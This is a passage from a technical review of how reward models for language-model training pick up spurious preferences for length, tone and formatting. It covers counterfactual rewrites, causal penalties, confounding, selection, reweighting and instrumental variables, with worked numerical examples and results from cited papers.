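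The loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, where the slope is zero and the tie has no effect on training. A gap of 1.39 gives a slope of 0.3, and the slope never exceeds 0.5. In their later work on direct preference optimisation, Moya and colleagues use this to save computation by selecting the ties with the largest gaps. They get about the same reduction in reliance on spurious features as from a larger random selection.

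Bharadwaj and colleagues instead labelled the rewritten response as the worse one. They had a language model exaggerate one of five attributes, such as jargon or vagueness, and fine-tuned reward models to reject the rewrite. The reward models then disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often reward models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general benchmark changed little. Labelling the exaggerated version as worse suits vagueness, which is usually a fault, but for length it risks teaching the reward model to penalise long correct answers, a bias that Fein and colleagues found in several newer models.

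He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, also put the suspected bias in the rejected response, but they start from human preference pairs. They change as little else as possible in the rejected response, leave the preferred one unchanged, and then check that the preferred one is still better. This adds bad warm responses to the data but no good neutral ones, which the developer would have to create by removing warmth from good responses.

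### Crome: changing quality and leaving style alone

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces Crome, which uses a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) to name the attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality or relevance. The model then rewrites answers to improve or damage one of these attributes while changing as little else as possible. The edit determines the label, with an improved answer preferred to the original and the original preferred to a damaged one. Crome never edits the spurious attributes and doesn't need a list of them.

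A more complete answer is usually longer, so training on these pairs alone could strengthen a length bias. Crome therefore also attaches pairs of answers, including the rewritten ones, to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer helps with that question, so the longer one should not score higher.

Crome averaged 85.5% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, using Gemma-2-9B as the base model and a Bradley–Terry loss. Ordinary training reached 79.1%, and RRM, an earlier augmentation method, reached 83.5%. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety questions, where it scored 84.1% against 73.1%. It scored lower than RRM on the "Chat-Hard" subset, 65.8% against 69.2%. A second benchmark changes the inputs in 23 ways that preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly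 was more accurate than RRM on 21 of them.

These are good results for general robustness, but they don't show that any particular gap in the data has been filled. The ties teach the reward model to ignore length when both answers are irrelevant. It could still reward length in relevant answers, because length is still linked with quality in the pairs with improved answers.

Crome's developers also tried making ties more directly, by paraphrasing an answer and labelling the two versions a tie. Every kind of tie they tested improved on training without ties, but the ties made with unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench average. They warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, and that the variation it produces doesn't resemble the variation a reward model has to handle in use.

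### Rewriting for length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, edited length directly. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, excluding the most extreme differences in length. They then used GPT-4o-mini to produce about 945,000 rewrites of two kinds. Content-fixed rewrites keep the meaning and change the length to match the other response in the pair. Length-fixed rewrites keep the length and change the content, for example by removing details or substituting information.

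The labels come largely from a reward model. Suppose it prefers a long response A to a short response B. The experimenters replace A with A′, which has the same content at B's length. If the reward model now prefers B, they take this as evidence that A had won because of its length, and they add the pair to the training data with B as the winner. In 47% of the 49,861 pairs, the preference flipped for more than half of the rewrites. For these pairs they also added the length-fixed rewrites, labelled as worse than the originals. The final training set had 412,286 pairs.

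The labelling depends on the assumption that, at equal length, any remaining preference reflects content. But A′ may lose because the rewriter cut something useful or made the text clumsy. The pair would still carry no information about length, since both responses are equally long, but the loss wouldn't show that A was the worse answer. A semantic filter meant to catch such cases kept about 99% of the rewrites, so either nearly all of them were sound or the filter was lenient.

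To measure the remaining bias, Kim and colleagues used pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response. A model that always preferred the longer response would score zero on this test, and one that guessed would score 50%. The original reward model agreed with people 24.9% of the time and the fully retrained one 49.3%, so the retrained model had lost most of its preference for length. However, it averaged only 50.6% on RewardBench, where guessing also scores about 50%, compared with 48.6% before retraining. Its score on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. All three of the retrained model's scores are close to what a model that scored responses at random would get.

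The language models trained on these scores did better than the benchmark average suggests. Their win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 28.5% with the original reward model to 32.6% with the retrained one, while their responses became 45% shorter. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. A competing method produced responses of similar length but won only 11.3% of comparisons, so brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement. The retrained reward model's scores must have contained some useful information about quality that the benchmark average didn't reflect.

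### What else a rewrite changes

A rewrite helps only to the extent that it changes the named attribute and nothing else. One example in Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthens a sentence on the benefits of exercise, but the longer version also mentions jogging, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels. Labelling the two versions as a tie would train a reward model to give no credit for extra information, and labelling the longer one as worse would train it to penalise it.

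*VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models used as judges, gives stricter instructions for rewriting. For each type of rewrite, they specify the attribute and passage to change, the rule for changing it, and the conditions for accepting the result. The prompt for shortening a text tells the rewriter to remove only redundancy and filler, and to keep every fact, number, name and claim. The exercise example would fail an equivalent test for lengthening a text.

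The rewriter's style can become a shortcut too. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) describes this in reward models that judge answers about images. In one dataset, POVID, the rejected answers were made by inserting hallucinations into correct ones. The reward models learned to associate bad answers with descriptions irrelevant to the question, but did not learn to check the answer against the image.

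The same could happen whenever the rewritten text is always the rejected response. In the data that Kim and colleagues built, the length-fixed rewrites make up about half of the pairs, and every one of them is rejected. A reward model can get those pairs right by recognising GPT-4o-mini's edits, which may be one reason for the weak benchmark results. Crome is less exposed because its rewrites are preferred when they improve an answer and rejected when they damage it. Another option is to pass both responses through the rewriter, so that its style appears in both.

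Selecting the most informative rewrites can increase the share of faulty ones. Crome keeps pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong, but a pair with the wrong label also looks like a mistake by the reward model. Similarly, if the reward model gives very different scores to two responses marked as a tie, it may have a strong bias, or the rewrite may have spoiled the answer. People should therefore check a sample after this selection, because faulty rewrites make up a smaller share of the data before it. The developer should also repeat the overlap table on the final dataset with "written by the rewriter" as an additional attribute, and check that there are both chosen and rejected responses among those the rewriter wrote and among those it didn't.

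## Finding hidden common causes and limiting the harm they do

A table of tone and label shows whether the data contain the responses that must be compared to set a penalty, but not why warm responses win more often, and the right penalty depends on the reason. In the first example dataset, raters chose the warm response in 400 of 500 pairs. Two different histories could have produced those numbers, and they require opposite penalties. No test on the finished table can distinguish them, so the developer has to find out who wrote the responses, how raters saw them and which pairs the pipeline discarded.

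### A common cause of tone and choice

Suppose a warm model and a neutral model answer the same 500 prompts, and the rating page always shows the warm model's answer first. Half of each model's answers are good, regardless of what the other model wrote, so each of the four combinations of good and bad occurs in 125 pairs. Raters pick the better answer when they notice a difference in quality, and the first answer otherwise. When only the second answer is good, they miss the difference one time in five.

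The warm answer then wins 400 pairs: 125 because it is better, 250 because the two answers tie, and 25 because raters overlooked the better answer. Tone affects none of these choices. The hidden confounder is which model wrote the answer, because that determines both the answer's tone and its position on the page.

| | Actually good | Actually bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, chosen | 250 | 150 | 400 |
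| Warm, rejected | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral, chosen | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Neutral, rejected | 150 | 250 | 400 |

An ideal score, 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones, averages 0.5 in both tones, so the marginal penalty is zero, but the conditional penalty is not. Among chosen answers, the ideal score averages 0.625 for warm ones and 1 for neutral ones, because a neutral answer in second place had to be good to be chosen. Among rejected answers, the averages are 0 and 0.375. Adding 0.375 to the score of every warm answer would make the warm and neutral averages equal in both groups, so the conditional penalty would push the reward model towards a bonus for warmth that the ideal score doesn't have.

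Asking raters to compare two answers already cancels the effect of some hidden causes, such as a generous rater or an easy prompt, because they affect both answers alike. These effects remain in single ratings. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, so book reviews would have both a more positive tone and more "helpful" votes. A hidden cause can distort paired data only if it favours one of the two answers, as the page layout does here, or changes how much weight the rater gives to tone.

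### Selection into the dataset

Now suppose the developer starts with 1,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is good and the other bad, and one is warm and the other neutral. Raters always choose the good answer, which is the warm one in 500 pairs. To remove labelling mistakes, the developer drops most pairs in which an older reward model disagrees with the rater. The older model tends to score warm answers higher, so the filter keeps 400 of the pairs in which the rater chose the warm answer and only 100 of those in which the rater chose the neutral one.

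The table of tone and label is the same as before, but here the label is always right. Among the answers that remain, 80% of the warm ones are good, compared with 20% of the neutral ones. The marginal penalty would penalise the ideal score for this difference, but the conditional penalty would be zero.

Veitch and colleagues define selection as a condition for entering the dataset that depends on both the attribute and the label. In their example, a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict rating in the dataset even if it doesn't among films in general.

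### Matching the penalty to the history

Veitch and colleagues prove what a counterfactually invariant predictor $f$ implies for observed data under each history. Content here means the part of the text that the attribute does not influence. The theorem has three parts:

| How the data arose | Further conditions | What invariance implies |
|---|---|---|
| The text influences the label, and the attribute and label may share a hidden cause | No selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
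| The text influences the label, and selection may depend on both attribute and label | No hidden common cause, and a purely spurious association | $f(X) \perp Z \mid L$ |
| The label influences the text | None | $f(X) \perp Z \mid L$ |

When a hidden cause such as placement affects both an answer's tone and the rater's choice, tone and content are independent in the full data but become associated when the data are split by label. This happens because content also affects the choice, so among chosen answers, those with better placement could win with weaker content. The marginal penalty avoids this problem because it doesn't condition on the label.

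With selection, by contrast, the conditional penalty fits. Filtering examples by tone and label links tone to content, because good content makes a favourable label more likely. Among examples with the same label, the filter gives no further information about content, so the link disappears.

The selection case also requires the association to be purely spurious. If a reassuring tone made medical advice more useful, for example, some warm answers would win partly because of their tone and could have weaker content than neutral winners. Tone and content would then be correlated again among answers with the same label. The marginal penalty doesn't require this condition.

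Human preference data usually fit one of the first two rows, because raters read the answers before choosing. The third row describes data in which someone fixes the label first, for example by asking a language model to write a deliberately bad answer. Many of the rewritten pairs in the previous section were made this way. A developer who mixes them with human comparisons has two causal structures in one dataset, and could compute a conditional penalty on the rewritten pairs and a marginal penalty on the human comparisons.

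The binned penalty of Wang and colleagues is marginal, which fits a hidden common cause but fits their sycophancy dataset less well. In that dataset, the phrase "Yes, you are right." was added to responses already labelled chosen or rejected, with a frequency that depended on the label. The original content is therefore independent of the phrase only among responses with the same label, which favours the conditional penalty.

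If the same data have both a hidden common cause and selection, neither of the first two rows applies, so the theorem gives no reason to expect either penalty to leave an invariant score alone. Adding both penalties does not solve the problem, because the two conditions are generally incompatible.

### What happened with the wrong penalty

Veitch and colleagues tested mismatched penalties by training BERT, an earlier language model, to classify Amazon reviews. In a synthetic experiment, they added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" and resampled the reviews so that the suffix was associated with the star rating. Because reviewers write the text to explain their rating, the label influences the text, so the conditional penalty is correct.

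The experimenters then swapped the suffixes in the test reviews and counted how often the predicted rating changed. The conditional penalty reduced this rate to 1.4%, while the best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. The marginal penalty could also make the classifier fairly insensitive to the suffix, but only with a large loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews.

The mismatch did more harm with real wording. The task was to predict whether a product had a "Clothing" tag, and the spurious attribute was the review's sentiment, approximated by its star rating. The experimenters replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The conditional penalty made the classifier less sensitive to these swaps, but the marginal penalty made it more sensitive than having no penalty at all.

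For helpfulness votes, which readers cast in response to the text, the marginal penalty was the right choice and reduced sensitivity. The experimenters had created the confounding by using a different threshold for "helpful" depending on the sentiment. Without a penalty, the classifier did worse than chance when the association between sentiment and votes was strongly reversed.

Another test used pairs of sentences in which words such as "not" tend to appear when the sentences contradict each other. Annotators had written the sentences to fit a given label, so the conditional penalty is again the appropriate one. This penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, while the marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training.

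These experiments strongly support working out the causal structure before choosing a penalty. They are weaker evidence about how well a developer can work out that structure, because the experimenters either built the association or knew how the annotators had worked.

### When tone and good content share a cause

Neither penalty works well if something makes responses both more formal and better. Suppose professionals wrote half of the responses in a dataset and amateurs wrote the other half. The professionals write formally 90% of the time, and their responses average 7 out of 10 for quality. The amateurs write formally 10% of the time, and their responses average 5. Even if formality has no effect on quality, formal responses will average 6.8 and informal ones 5.2.

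The gap of 1.6 is a real difference in quality, and the marginal penalty will train the reward model to ignore it. The conditional penalty can do similar damage, because even among chosen responses, the formal ones are more likely to be written by professionals. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation, since their theorem assumes that content is independent of the attribute except for any link that selection creates. If the dataset records who wrote each response, the developer can compare formal and informal responses separately for professionals and amateurs, and the gap is zero within each group.

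The topic can cause the same problem. Questions about professional topics such as contract law attract formal, careful responses, while questions about films attract chattier, looser ones. With single ratings, a penalty on formality would discard some of that difference in care.

With preference pairs, the damage can be smaller because both responses answer the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change if the reward model lowers its scores for every response to a legal question by the same amount. The model can therefore close the gap between formal and informal responses without changing the ranking within any pair. But it may instead learn to score careful legal reasoning lower, which also narrows the gap.

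### When an unlisted attribute comes along

Warm responses may also agree with the user more often. Suppose 70% of warm responses and 30% of neutral ones agree with the user, the reward model adds 1 point for agreement, and the developer has listed only warmth as a spurious attribute. Warm responses then score 0.4 points higher on average, and the penalty acts on that gap.

One way to close the gap is to stop rewarding agreement. Another is to keep the point for agreement and deduct 0.4 from every warm response. The average scores then match, but the reward model still rewards agreement and has a new bias against warmth. The MMD may still detect a difference, although other variation in the scores can make it hard to see.

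Veitch and colleagues warn more generally that when the causal diagram omits a common cause of the attribute and the text, a score can be statistically independent of the attribute and still depend on it causally. Here the common cause might be an instruction to "be supportive" that made the model both warm and agreeable.

The developer can look for such attributes by tabulating other measurable properties against the listed one. If, for example, agreement is much more common among warm responses, the penalty should compare all four combinations of tone and agreement. This requires six pairwise comparisons instead of one, and enough responses in every combination, so it is practical only for a few attributes.

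### When users choose their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied a hidden cause that is likely to be common in data from real users. A person's goal in using a language model influences both the prompts they write and the responses they prefer. Someone who wants help asks ordinary questions and prefers useful answers, while someone checking for dangerous behaviour asks for dangerous things and prefers safe answers. Even if the two would judge the same pair of responses differently, the data may never show it, because they ask different questions.

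This is the common cause behind the previous section's case study of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, which used the HH-RLHF dataset. The experimenters varied how closely the user's objective matched the type of prompt. The scores below 55% came from models trained on data in which the two always matched, then tested on mismatched cases, such as judging the helpfulness of answers to a prompt from the harmlessness set.

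The experimenters knew which objective applied to each comparison, but all three reward model designs still did little better than guessing when the objective and prompt type always went together in the data. Most user logs don't record the objective, so a developer using them couldn't pick out test cases where the objective and prompt type don't match. The results therefore probably show the problem under favourable conditions.

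The experiment tested generalisation to new combinations of user and prompt, and did not involve a causal penalty. It is relevant to debiasing because users' objectives can also be associated with an attribute. For example, dangerous prompts often receive refusals, and the people who write them tend to prefer refusals. A penalty on the stern tone of refusals could then lower the reward for correct refusals.

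### Randomising and recording

The simplest remedy is for the developer to assign prompts to raters at random, so that a rater's objective can't influence which prompts they see. Similarly, if the developer randomizes the order of the answers, nothing about an answer can influence its position. In the example with the warm model, putting each model's answer first in half of the comparisons would reduce the warm model's wins from 400 to about 250, because both models would then benefit equally from ties and oversights.

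*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) treats crowdsourced datasets as randomised experiments because random assignment removes every influence outside the text on who reads what. But it doesn't separate the properties within a text. For example, if professional writers produce both a more formal tone and better content, the two remain correlated whoever reads the responses.

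Where randomisation isn't possible, the developer should at least record the rater, the position of each response, the model that wrote it, the source of the prompt and the time of the rating. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues for recording the conditions of annotation as well, since a rater's state might change during the work and systematically distort the labels. For instance, a tired rater might rely more on a response's friendly opening and check fewer facts, which the rater's identity alone would not reveal.

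*BA-DPO* (2026) uses the annotator's identity directly. It adds a bias term to direct preference optimisation for each recorded attribute, such as length or formatting. One version estimates a single value for all annotators, and another a shared average plus a deviation for each annotator. Ordinary direct preference optimisation learned the bias in every setting tested, and BA-DPO removed most of it without moving the language model further from its starting point. The bias term can't distinguish an annotator who likes long answers from one who happened to see long answers that were better, so BA-DPO also benefits from random assignment.

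Raters can also record why they made a choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* introduces ReCouPLe, which turns each written reason into a direction in the model's embedding space and trains the model to score along that direction. ReCouPLe scores an agent's sequences of actions, but the idea could also apply to text. A reason such as "It cites the right tax rule" gives the reward model more information than the choice alone. The reasons may be incomplete, though, since people don't always know that a friendly tone influenced them.

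### Adjusting for what the data record

Once the developer has recorded a common cause $C$, the standard correction is the backdoor adjustment. It compares tones within each level of $C$ and then averages over the levels:

$$P(L=1 \mid do(Z=z)) = \sum_c P(L=1 \mid Z=z, C=c)\,P(C=c)$$

The notation $do(Z=z)$ means setting the tone to $z$ rather than observing it. Suppose the warm answer came first in 80% of pairs instead of all of them. With the same raters as before, a warm answer wins 80% of the time from first place and 20% from second, so it wins 68% overall. Half of all answers are in each position, so the adjusted rate for warm answers is the average of 80% and 20%, or 50%. The adjusted rate for neutral answers is also 50%, so the apparent effect of warmth disappears.

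The developer can build the same correction into the training loss by computing the penalty within each level of $C$. This requires overlap at every level. If the warm answer always came first, there would be no warm answers in second place, so the adjustment would be undefined.

When there are too many recorded variables to divide the data into groups, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) recommends double machine learning. One model predicts the outcome from the context, and another predicts the attribute from the same context. The method then estimates the attribute's effect from the two models' prediction errors on data that neither saw in training. Like the backdoor adjustment, it corrects only for recorded causes.

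As a rule, the developer should adjust only for things that happened before the model wrote the response or that the rating process determined independently of the text. Whether the user continued the conversation, for example, may depend on both the tone and the quality of the answer, so comparing only conversations that continued would introduce the same distortion as including only those conversations in the dataset.

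### Weighting user feedback

User feedback such as clicks and upvotes is cheap to collect but highly selected, because most people never leave any. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues correct for this by weighting each observed example according to its propensity, the probability that a user gives feedback on that response. If users react to 40% of factual answers but only 4% of chatty ones, the usual inverse weights are 2.5 and 25. The 400 reactions to 1,000 factual answers then count as 1,000, as do the 40 reactions to 1,000 chatty ones.

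*CausalRM* also uses a loss that corrects for annotation errors. Language models trained with its scores improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks. The weights address selection, not a hidden common cause of tone and preference. If something unrecorded affects both whether people respond and what they like, the estimated propensities will also be wrong.

The same research group examined a harder version of the problem in which users only ever give positive signals. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use copying as the example. Users often copy a satisfactory factual answer but rarely copy part of a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if the user liked the response and $T$ be 1 if the user is disposed to act on it. The observed signal is

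$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

A user who doesn't copy a response may therefore have disliked it, not been inclined to copy it, or both. The group's method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability of each explanation and uses these estimates to train the reward model. The resulting loss is unbiased if the probabilities are correct, but that condition is hard to meet because the copy rate alone can't separate the explanations. If users copy 40% of some type of response, they may like all of those responses and copy 40% of what they like, or they may like only 40% and copy every one they like.

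To test ImplicitRM, the experimenters hid some of the positive ratings in three datasets of explicit ratings. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, a naive model that treated every response without a recorded positive rating as disliked explained about 12% of the variation in true preferences. Plain propensity weighting explained 6%, and ImplicitRM explained 31%. The weighted model also treated these responses as disliked, so some of the labels it reweighted were wrong. On the other two datasets, plain weighting did slightly or moderately better than the naive model.

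ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive model was larger when fewer satisfied users gave feedback. On UltraFeedback, its advantage in $R^2$, the share of variation explained, was about 0.65 when 10% of liked responses produced a signal and about 0.10 when 90% did. The experimenters simulated the missing feedback, so these results don't show how well the method handles the unrecorded reasons why real users stay silent.

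### Combining a prediction model with randomised data

Propensity weighting fails if the propensities are wrong, and a model that predicts people's responses fails if confounded data have misled it. A doubly robust method combines the two and needs only one of them to be right. Lin and colleagues apply this to training a language model $f$ on single texts with numerical ratings. They estimate the average rating that the model's texts would receive as

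$$\hat V(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(X_i)\,\big[Y_i - \hat g(X_i)\big] + \frac{1}{m}\sum_j v(\tilde X_j)\,\hat g(\tilde X_j)$$

The second sum uses an outcome model $\hat g$ to predict ratings for texts $\tilde X_j$ from a fixed language model $f_0$. The first sum corrects those predictions with real ratings $Y_i$ of texts that readers received at random, with known probabilities. If $\hat g$ predicts 60 for a kind of text and randomly assigned readers give it 45 on average, the correction subtracts 15. The weight $w$ is the probability that the model being trained would write a text, divided by the probability that a reader received it. The weight $v$ has the same numerator, but divides it by the probability that $f_0$ would write the text.

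The estimate is unbiased if either the assignment probabilities or the outcome model is correct. In a randomised experiment the developer knows the probabilities, so $\hat g$ can learn from a much larger confounded dataset. Ordinary RLHF resembles the second sum without this correction.

Lin and colleagues compared a doubly robust method with one that relied on an outcome model alone, using texts about the Hong Kong protests. Readers had rated the texts by how strongly they thought the United States should support Hong Kong. To imitate extreme confounding, Lin and colleagues reversed the sign of every rating used to train the outcome model. The method that relied on the outcome model alone became significantly worse, while the doubly robust method improved slightly, which they leave for future work to explain. GPT-4 judged the results, and its agreement with human judges was low, though similar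 to the human judges' agreement with one another.

The method still needs some randomised data, which must cover the kinds of text that the language model will write. An outcome model can also add noise. When no artificial confounding was added, a simpler version that used only the randomised ratings did better on the Hong Kong texts. Lin and colleagues leave an extension to paired preferences for future work, so developers can't yet apply the method directly to most reward model data.

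Even a perfect estimate would include any undeserved liking for warmth, because it measures how readers respond to a text. Randomisation and reweighting remove distortions in how the data arose, but if the raters themselves favour warm answers, the developer still needs a penalty or counterfactual examples to remove that preference.

### Instruments and their demands

An instrument can sometimes reveal the effect of an attribute even when a common cause is unrecorded. An instrument is something that changes the attribute but has no other connection to the outcome. *Dual Instrumental Method for Confounded Kernelized Bandits* (2022) gives a standard example from economics. Customer sentiment influences both prices and sales, so comparing sales at different prices is misleading. But the cost of fuel affects sales only by changing the price, and the paper uses changes of this kind to isolate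 the price's own effect.

For tone, a developer could randomly add an instruction to write warmly. Let $A$ be 1 when the language model receives this instruction. The effect of warmth on the rater's approval is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, L)}{\mathrm{Cov}(A, Z)}$$

Suppose the instruction raises the share of warm responses from 30% to 70% and the approval rate from 50% to 54%. Dividing the 4-point rise in approval by the 40-point rise in warm responses implies that making a response warm raises its chance of approval by about 10 percentage points. If the effect differs between responses, this figure applies only to those whose tone the instruction changed, provided the instruction never makes a response less warm.

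*Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs* (2022) gives the formal conditions an instrument must meet in sequential decisions. The instrument may influence the reward only through the state and action, the hidden confounder must average zero at every value of the instrument, and the instrument must produce enough variation in the data. A random instruction easily meets the condition on the confounder. It is harder to ensure that the instruction affects approval only by changing the tone, since a model told to be warm may also write longer answers.

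If the extra length raises approval by 2 points, half of the estimated effect in the example comes from length. A weak instrument makes this error larger. If the instruction raised the share of warm responses by only 5 points, the same 2-point rise would add 0.40 to the estimate.

Fokoué proposes randomly assigned response templates as an instrument for the quality of a response, but reports no experiment. The instrument must affect preferences only through quality, but the templates are meant to constrain format independently of content. A template that changes only the format would affect preferences through a surface feature, which violates that requirement. Templates seem better suited to measuring how much raters respond to format. The developer could compare this average effect with the reward model's own response to format, but it would not replace the model's training data.

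### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Often none of these remedies is fully available, and the developer has to consider how much a remaining hidden cause could matter. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) points out that evaluating a decision rule is generally impossible if hidden causes can be arbitrarily strong, so it begins by assuming a limit on their influence. In a sensitivity analysis, the developer varies this limit and checks how the conclusion changes.

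Suppose raters grade how much they like single responses on a numerical scale, and warm responses score 0.6 points higher after adjustment for everything recorded. Let $U$ be a hidden yes/no cause. In a linear model, where $U$ has the same effect at both levels of tone,

$$\text{observed effect} = \tau + \gamma\,\big[P(U{=}1 \mid Z{=}1) - P(U{=}1 \mid Z{=}0)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the effect of warmth itself and $\gamma$ is the effect of the hidden cause. If the hidden cause raises the grade by 0.8 and is 50 percentage points more common among warm responses, it accounts for $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ of the observed effect. Warmth accounts for the other 0.2.

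To explain the whole 0.6, a hidden cause with the same effect would have to be 75 points more common among warm responses. With the 50-point difference, its effect would have to be 1.2. The developer can judge whether this is plausible by multiplying the effect of each recorded cause by the difference in how common it is. If the strongest recorded cause accounts for 0.05, a hidden cause would have to account for twelve times as much.

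How to treat the 0.4 depends on the hidden cause. If the cause is the writer's expertise, the 0.4 reflects better content, and a penalty that removes the full 0.6 discards useful information. If the cause is the position on the page, the reward model should not learn any of the 0.4.

The arithmetic is only approximate for a Bradley–Terry reward model, which is logistic and so measures effects as shifts in log-odds. A given shift changes the probability of winning less when the outcome is already nearly certain. Averaging over a hidden cause therefore changes the apparent effect of warmth even without confounding. Suppose warmth raises the log-odds of winning by 1, while a hidden cause unrelated to tone raises them by 1 in half of the cases and lowers them by 1 in the rest. Around an even chance of winning, the apparent effect of warmth would be about 0.8 rather than 1.

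The linear formula can still be close when the effects are modest. If the numbers in the example are shifts in log-odds, and wins and losses are about equally common overall, the observed effect would be 0.59 instead of the 0.60 the formula predicts. If the hidden cause shifted the log-odds by 4 instead of 0.8, the formula would predict 2.2, but the observed effect would be about 1.7. *Sense and Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) notes that a logistic model of this kind doesn't directly lead to a tractable analysis, and uses a different model in which one parameter measures the hidden cause's link to the treatment and another its link to the outcome. The developer of a reward model can also simulate choices with a hidden cause of a chosen strength and see what effect appears.

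Methods that use propensity weights can instead limit how far a hidden cause can change the odds of treatment. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) does this with the marginal sensitivity model. Suppose the recorded context gives a response a 50% chance of being warm, and the developer sets the limit at a factor of 2. The true probability could then be anywhere from 33% to 67%, so a warm response's inverse weight could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3 instead of exactly 2. The limit comes from prior beliefs about the hidden cause, so the developer should report results for several values, including the smallest one at which the effect of warmth could be zero.

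## Measuring tone, stance and formatting with a classifier

The overlap table, the weights and the penalty all require a value of the attribute for every response. A program can count some attributes exactly, such as the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and can use rules to find others, such as headings, bullet points and emoji. Warmth, confidence and agreement with the user have to be judged, usually by a language model. These judged labels contain more errors than counts do, though an exact count can also measure the wrong thing.

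### Exact counts of the wrong thing

A developer who penalises length usually wants to discourage padding. Token count measures length without error, but it can't distinguish 400 tokens of useful instructions from an equally long answer that starts repeating itself after 150. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem as a gap between what people care about, which is not recorded in the data, and the proxy that is. For instance, a hospital may use a model that predicts the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. Even exact cost records can understate the needs of patients who had trouble getting treatment.

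Bharadwaj and colleagues describe length bias as a preference for longer answers even when the extra length adds no substance. But in the training data, they label the longer response in each pair as having the bias. The same 100-token answer therefore counts as verbose when paired with a 50-token answer and concise when paired with a 200-token one.

A developer could measure padding itself by asking a language model to delete only repetition and filler, then recording how much shorter the answer gets. This measure is closer to the concept, but it depends on what the model classifies as filler, so it needs the same checks as a tone label.

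Rules can detect a feature, but they can't always tell whether it is a fault. A bulleted list is out of place in a letter of condolence but not in an answer to a user who asked for one. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o record both whether the user had asked for a list and whether each response was a list.

### Star ratings and word lists

When nobody has labelled the attribute, researchers often use something already in the data as a proxy. For Amazon reviews, Veitch and colleagues used the star rating as a proxy for sentiment, with one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive. This requires no extra labelling, but a reviewer can give a watch four stars and spend the whole review complaining about the strap. For the sentence pairs, they used the presence of any of a small set of negation words as a proxy for whether the writer intended negation. A list like this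 can wrongly count the "not" in "not only cheap but sturdy" as negation and miss "fails to".

Wang and colleagues studied discrimination by using word lists to select 35,567 examples from HH-RLHF that contained demographic terms. They defined 60 bins, one for each combination of four age groups, three genders and five races. The lists include "old" for elderly people, "native" for indigenous people and "sophisticated" for the middle-aged. If the filter ignored context, a question about an old laptop would have counted as demographic content. The lists also put "gay" and "lesbian" in the non-binary category, which mixes sexual orientation with gender, a problem that better word matching would not fix.

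In their sycophancy experiment, by contrast, they inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." themselves, so a program can find it without error. But the user in their prompt template always suggests the correct answer, so the phrase marks agreement with a user who is right, which most people would not call sycophancy.

Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *MATE*, measured how well lists of Korean expressions detect four features of chatbot responses. They had two people label 200 responses without seeing the lists. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they match no more often than by chance.

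| Feature | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between list and people |
|---|---|---|
| Stock transitions, such as "Let's continue" | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Colloquial style | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Formal style | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Agreement with the user | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The list worked almost perfectly for stock transitions, which use a few fixed phrases. People recognised formality just as reliably, but a list of four sentence endings detected it less reliably. For agreement, the list missed 51 of the roughly 114 responses in which people found agreement, and wrongly flagged 9 others. The 0.61 figure covers only responses that the two people had labelled the same way from the start, which were probably the easier ones.

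### Style and sentiment on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adjusted its rankings for four features that a program can count: tokens, headings, bold text and lists. They added the differences between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

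$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\text{tokens}_A - \text{tokens}_B}{\text{tokens}_A + \text{tokens}_B}$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of style feature $k$. Because of the division, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

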